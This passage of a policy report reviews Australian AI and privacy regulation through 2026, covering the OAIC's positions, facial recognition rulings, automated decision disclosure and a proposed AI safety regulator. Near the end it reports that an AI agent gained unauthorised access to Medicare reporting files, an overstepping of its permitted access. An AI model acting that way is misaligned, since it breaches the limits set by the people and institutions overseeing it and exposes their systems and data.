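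One dissent came from the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner (OVIC), which oversees privacy and freedom of information in Victoria's public sector. Its work is closer to the OAIC's than that of any other body discussed here, but OVIC (2024) preferred Option 3 because the guardrails would then apply consistently to organisations of every size and sector. It criticised the Privacy Act's small business exemption and warned against copying it, since a small firm can easily obtain AI and do serious harm with it.

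OVIC had just investigated a child protection worker who entered a significant amount of personal information into ChatGPT. It found breaches of at least two of Victoria's privacy principles and ordered the department responsible to prohibit generative AI text tools in child protection work. This supports the OAIC's view that privacy regulators can already act against harmful uses of AI. But OVIC could act only after the worker had entered the information, and it concluded that Australia should ban high-risk uses and keep the guardrails for lower-risk ones. That would be a drastic policy under the Department's definition of high-risk uses, which covers software for screening job applicants.

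Several groups wanted a new law and a new body. In its *Submission to the proposal for mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings* (2024), the think tank Per Capita called for an economy-wide AI Commissioner under an Australian AI Act. It also wanted lists of high-, medium- and low-risk uses to avoid confusion. The Australian Human Rights Commission supported Option 3 in *Mandatory Guardrails for AI in High-risk Settings* (2024) and proposed an AI Commissioner who would advise organisations, educate the public and help existing regulators build their skills. Part of this Commissioner's role would be to support bodies like the OAIC, which weakens the objection that a new body must either duplicate their work or lack their knowledge.

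Angus, Bailo and colleagues wanted a central body to apply the guardrails to the public sector and keep the rules up to date. They thought it might be closed once other regulators could cope. The OAIC would have started without such a body and perhaps added one later. Starting with a central body has an advantage if the gaps in existing law are as poorly understood as the OAIC said, because it could look for them across the whole economy.

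The Human Technology Institute thought either Option 2 or Option 3 could work if Parliament drafted the law carefully, but it was worried about delay. It noted that Meta had let European customers opt out of having their personal data used to train its AI models, but had not offered Australians the same choice because no Australian law required it. The example supports the OAIC's call for stronger privacy law and shows that Australians could miss out on protections while they wait for it.

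## What happened in 2025 and 2026

The government never legislated the ten guardrails, so the OAIC had to regulate AI with the Privacy Act. In September 2025 the OAIC told the Productivity Commission that, without AI-specific legislation, regulators had to show how existing law applied to AI. By then it had begun to do this in a few cases, with mixed results.

### Medical scans as training data

I-MED is Australia's largest diagnostic imaging network, with 250 clinics. It set up a company, Annalise.ai, with the health AI firm Harrison.ai. In September 2024, media reports alleged that I-MED had shared patients' scans with Annalise.ai to train a diagnostic model. The OAIC's *Report into preliminary inquiries of I-MED*, published on 31 July 2025, confirmed this. Between April 2020 and January 2022, I-MED shared fewer than 30 million imaging studies and a similar number of written reports without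 notifying the patients or asking for their consent.

This would normally be a problem under APP 6, which restricts the use and disclosure of personal information for a new purpose. Health information gets extra protection: without consent or another exception, the new purpose must relate directly to the original one. I-MED argued that none of this applied because the files were no longer personal information. Before sharing them, it:

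- replaced names, addresses, phone numbers and patient numbers with scrambled codes;
- changed dates to random ones within a set number of years;
- grouped certain details into large cohorts so that unusual patients would not stand out;
- removed text that appeared on or near the edge of a scan.

Its contract also prohibited Annalise.ai from re-identifying patients or passing the data on.

Carly Kind, the Privacy Commissioner, accepted I-MED's argument and closed the inquiry. A few files had included personal information by mistake, but the companies had dealt with them. Some risk of re-identification remained, but the legal test is whether a person is "reasonably identifiable", which depends partly on how costly and difficult it would be to identify them. If matching datasets becomes cheaper, the same files could become personal information again.

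OAIC staff checked samples that the companies provided but did not do a full audit. The *Statement on closure of preliminary inquiries with I-MED, Harrison.ai and Annalise* notes that the OAIC did not open an investigation or compel anyone to produce documents. The report also warned readers not to treat it as an endorsement of I-MED's practices.

The OAIC presented the case to the Productivity Commission as an example of good privacy practice. That is fair, since the Privacy Act gave I-MED a strong reason to de-identify the scans. But once the scans were de-identified, the rules on notice, use and accuracy no longer applied. In 2024 the OAIC had matched the accuracy rule, APP 10, to the guardrail on data quality. That match does not hold for I-MED's data, because the Act did not require anyone to check whether the scans represented the patients on whom doctors would use the model.

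The Therapeutic Goods Administration may fill this gap for medical device software, where it oversees the use of AI. It would not oversee a hiring tool trained on de-identified CVs.

### Facial recognition at Bunnings and Kmart

The hardware chain Bunnings used facial recognition in 62 stores between 2018 and 2021 to deal with crime by repeat offenders. In November 2024 Kind found that Bunnings had breached the Privacy Act. Monash University's *Bunnings decision may open door to facial recognition surveillance free-for-all* lists the main findings: customers had not consented, signs were unclear or missing, staff lacked training, Bunnings had no clear policy for the information, and the scanning went beyond what was reasonably necessary to reduce crime.

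Bunnings appealed to the Administrative Review Tribunal, which partly overturned the decision in February 2026. Under APP 3.3, an organisation generally needs consent to collect sensitive information, including the facial data Bunnings collected. According to Bright Law's *Case note*, the Tribunal found that an exception applied because facial recognition was a suitable and effective response to retail crime by repeat offenders. National Law Review's *Mixed Blessings* (2026) adds that the Tribunal considered serious threats to staff and customers.

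The Tribunal agreed with Kind that Bunnings had breached APP 1 and APP 5. According to the OAIC's summary of the ruling, Bunnings had not given people appropriate notice and should have completed a "formal, structured and documented" risk assessment.

This supports the OAIC's 2024 argument that APP 1 and APP 5 already impose some of the guardrails' requirements. The risk assessment the Tribunal expects is also fairly close to a compulsory privacy impact assessment, a reform the OAIC had wanted from Parliament.

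The Act gave less guidance on whether Bunnings could scan customers' faces at all. Kind and the Tribunal applied the same law to the same stores and reached opposite conclusions. The fair and reasonable test might not have prevented this, because they would still have had to weigh the crime problem against the privacy of every customer.

Enforcement was also slow. Bunnings stopped using the system in 2021, and the Tribunal ruled more than four years later. In January 2024, the government argued for preventive rules partly because of delays like this.

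In July 2026 the OAIC updated its guidance to reflect the ruling. Its *Privacy Commissioner publishes updated guidance on facial recognition in retail spaces* emphasises that the Tribunal confirmed a "high bar" for the technology. Bunnings apparently believes it can meet that standard. iTnews' *Bunnings to deploy facial recognition from early 2027* reports that the rollout will start in South Australia. Information Age's *Bunnings to scan shoppers' faces across Australia* (2026) reports warnings from privacy experts about a dangerous precedent.

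Kind made a similar decision against the retailer Kmart in September 2025, over a facial recognition system aimed at refund fraud. Kmart also appealed. According to a November 2025 Senate briefing by the OAIC, the Tribunal put the case on hold until 21 days after the Bunnings ruling. The Tribunal doesn't appear to have published a decision since. Kmart may have a harder case if the threats to people in Bunnings stores were important to the outcome of that appeal, because refund fraud is less dangerous.

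### Disclosing automated decisions

From 10 December 2026, organisations bound by the Privacy Act must disclose certain automated decisions in their privacy policies. The duty applies when a computer program uses personal information to make, or substantially help make, a decision that could significantly affect someone's rights or interests. The policy must describe the kinds of decisions and the kinds of personal information involved.

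The duty covers ordinary software as well as AI. Neely (2026), in *Australia is getting AI obligations, not an AI law*, notes that under the OAIC's guidance an organisation cannot avoid the duty by having a person review the output. For example, a bank still has the duty if an employee approves whatever its loan model recommends.

But the bank has to describe its practices only in general terms. The loan applicant in the earlier example might read that the bank uses transaction records to assess applications, but he would not learn that the model had guessed he was separated, or that the bank rejected him because of this.

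There is also some evidence that organisations may ignore a duty like this. Federal agencies already have to disclose automated decision-making under the Freedom of Information Act. In a speech in August 2026, Information Commissioner Elizabeth Tydd said that only four of the 23 agencies authorised to use automated decision-making had disclosed it, according to MLex's *Australian watchdog urges greater transparency in government AI use* (2026). Some of the other 19 may not have been using it, so they did not necessarily all break the law. Still, this is a poor result for agencies that the OAIC regulates directly, and the new duty also applies to a large part of the private sector.

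In January 2025 the OAIC recommended to the Attorney-General's Department that transparency duties apply to automated decisions whether or not they involve personal information. The new duty applies only to decisions that involve personal information.

In April 2026, the government was still developing a separate framework for automated decisions in government services, in response to the royal commission into robodebt. It was also still considering whether people should have a right to meaningful information about how an organisation made an automated decision about them.

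### How much privacy reform arrived

The disclosure duty came from the Privacy and Other Legislation Amendment Act 2024, the first round of changes after the Privacy Act Review. The Act also gave people a right to sue over serious invasions of privacy and required the OAIC to write a children's online privacy code. It included some of what the OAIC had asked for in 2023, but left out most of the reforms that would have changed how organisations use AI.

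| Reform the OAIC supported in 2023 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| More transparency about automated decisions | Enacted in 2024; applies from 10 December 2026 |
| A mid-tier penalty and infringement notices | Enacted in 2024 |
| Fair and reasonable test | Not law |
| Privacy impact assessments for high-risk activities at every organisation the Act covers | Not law |
| Rights to an explanation, to object and to request erasure | Not law |

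The enforcement powers may be useful for the disclosure duty. Infringement notices suit this kind of breach because an official can often tell that a privacy policy is missing something by reading it. The OAIC (2026) announced its first infringement and compliance notices on 3 December, a week before the duty took effect.

In an interim report in August 2025, the Productivity Commission proposed a different reform from the fair and reasonable test. The reform would let organisations choose to meet their Privacy Act obligations by acting in people's best interests. The Commission also opposed a right to erasure.

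The OAIC objected that courts might need years to settle what "best interest" meant, noting that a similar duty in financial services had taken three years to reach a court. A company handling millions of people's data would also struggle to work out what was best for each person. The OAIC thought "fair and reasonable" would be clearer because privacy and consumer law already use those concepts.

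This is a good argument against the Commission's proposal, but it does not show that the OAIC's own test would be certain. Bunnings shows how much regulators and tribunals can disagree even about existing privacy rules. The OAIC's better argument was that it expected the new test to curtail excessive data collection. Organisations can currently collect what is "reasonably necessary" for their activities, but the OAIC said many collect far more than they need, such as dates of birth and location data.

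By late November 2026 the government had released a draft privacy bill, according to Neely. Even if the bill includes the fair and reasonable test, Parliament would be passing the test more than three years after the OAIC asked for it. By then the government was already planning new rules for AI, although it had not finished the privacy reforms that the OAIC wanted first.

### How the guardrails disappeared

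In its 2025 submission to the Productivity Commission, the OAIC supported a "gap analysis" of the Privacy Act and other regulatory schemes to find out whether AI needed more regulation. This was close to its 2023 position. However, in its November 2025 briefing for the Senate, the OAIC still supported the guardrails and preferred Option 2, the framework law that existing regulators would apply.

The government published a voluntary AI safety standard with ten guardrails in September 2024. In October 2025 the National AI Centre, which helps businesses adopt AI, condensed the guardrails into six practices.

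The government released its National AI Plan on 2 December 2025. The Australian Government (2026) summarised the plan on 1 April in its reply to a Senate committee on AI. It said that established laws would "remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks, and listed privacy first among those laws. A new AI Safety Institute, with $29.8 million over four years, would test frontier models and advise ministers and regulators, but would not be a regulator itself.

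By contrast, the Senate committee's first recommendation in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024) was a dedicated law for high-risk AI across the whole economy, in line with Option 3. The government responded to this recommendation with a general discussion of AI safety and did not mention the mandatory guardrails.

The OAIC therefore got only part of Option 2. Existing regulators kept responsibility for AI, but no framework law gave them common definitions and duties. In one respect this was worse for the OAIC than Option 1, which would have written the guardrails into some existing laws.

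It was also unclear whether existing regulators had the capacity for this. In its briefing, the OAIC noted that changes to money laundering law would add about 120,000 entities to those it supervised from July 2026, with no extra funding. DP-REG, the forum the OAIC had offered as an example of coordination, was still not officially permanent, although the competition regulator had recommended that the government make it so. In the same briefing, the OAIC described the forum's joint submissions as mostly raising awareness of the forum's work.

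### The Medicare breach and the AI safety regulator

The government's position changed again in 2026. *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026), by the law firm Baker McKenzie, describes a speech by Prime Minister Anthony Albanese on 15 July as a significant shift. *From patchwork to playbook* (Webb, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026) reports that a joint select committee on AI followed on 20 August. In September, a government consultation paper proposed safety conditions for training frontier models, including incident reporting. The government planned to legislate national AI standards in early 2027.

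That month OpenAI also told the government that one of its agents had gained unauthorised access to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service in June. Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent accessed public and non-public files, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Advances Planned AI Safety Regulator After Medicare Access Incident* (2026). Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said the effect on systems was minor, but called the unauthorised access and the delay in reporting it "completely unacceptable".

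The incident complicates the OAIC's view of itself as the default regulator of AI. The Privacy Act would not apply to the files if they held only statistics that could not identify anyone. If they did identify patients, the OAIC could ask whether the agency had protected them properly, as APP 11 requires, and perhaps whether OpenAI had collected the information lawfully. But the government complained mainly about an AI system that got out of control and a company that took months to report it, and privacy law deals with those problems only indirectly.

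The 2024 guardrails might not have solved the reporting problem either. They covered security, testing and monitoring, but none of the ten was specifically a duty to report incidents to a regulator.

On 10 November 2026 the government proposed an AI safety regulator, which ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) describes as a response to the incident. According to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, companies that develop frontier AI would have to:

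- maintain security controls while they develop and deploy their models;
- assess the risks;
- have independent third parties evaluate the models;
- publish their safety and security frameworks;
- promptly report incidents to the regulator.

The regulator, with technical help from the AI Safety Institute, would monitor compliance and could impose "significant" penalties. The government also released a review of the Medicare incident. Its 18 recommendations included mandatory reporting of unauthorised access by AI systems and possible changes to criminal law for companies that fail to prevent harmful conduct.

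The proposal is much narrower than the AI Act and regulator that the OAIC opposed in 2024.

| | Option 3 (2024) | AI safety regulator (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who would have duties | Developers and deployers of high-risk AI, and developers of general-purpose models | Companies that develop frontier AI |
| Main risks | Harm to rights, health, legal position, groups and society | Failures of safety and security in frontier models |
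| A bank that uses AI to assess loans | Covered if the use is high-risk | Not covered as a user of AI |

Most of the OAIC's objections to Option 3 are weaker against this regulator, which would mainly need to understand frontier models and their security and would probably duplicate less of the OAIC's work. The OAIC had also not ruled out a later AI regulator, and the Medicare incident exposed a gap that one could fill.

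But the new regulator's remit is too narrow to cover most of the everyday problems the OAIC raised in its submissions. I-MED would not come under the regulator merely for sharing scans, nor would Bunnings merely for using facial recognition. If an AI system wrongly rejected someone's loan application, that person would still have to work out which existing regulator to complain to.

Parliament's joint select committee wanted closer supervision of AI companies before the announcement. In October it recommended placing independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). Its final report in November made more than 40 recommendations. Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI* reports that the inquiry wanted a dedicated parliamentary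 committee to monitor AI alongside the proposed regulator. The government had not yet adopted any of the recommendations.

The OAIC does not appear to have commented publicly on the new regulator. When Marles spoke about closer cooperation, he named only bodies that work on cyber security, and the OAIC was not among them. The two regulators would still need an agreement on incidents, because both might have a reason to investigate if, for example, an AI agent broke into a database of patient records.
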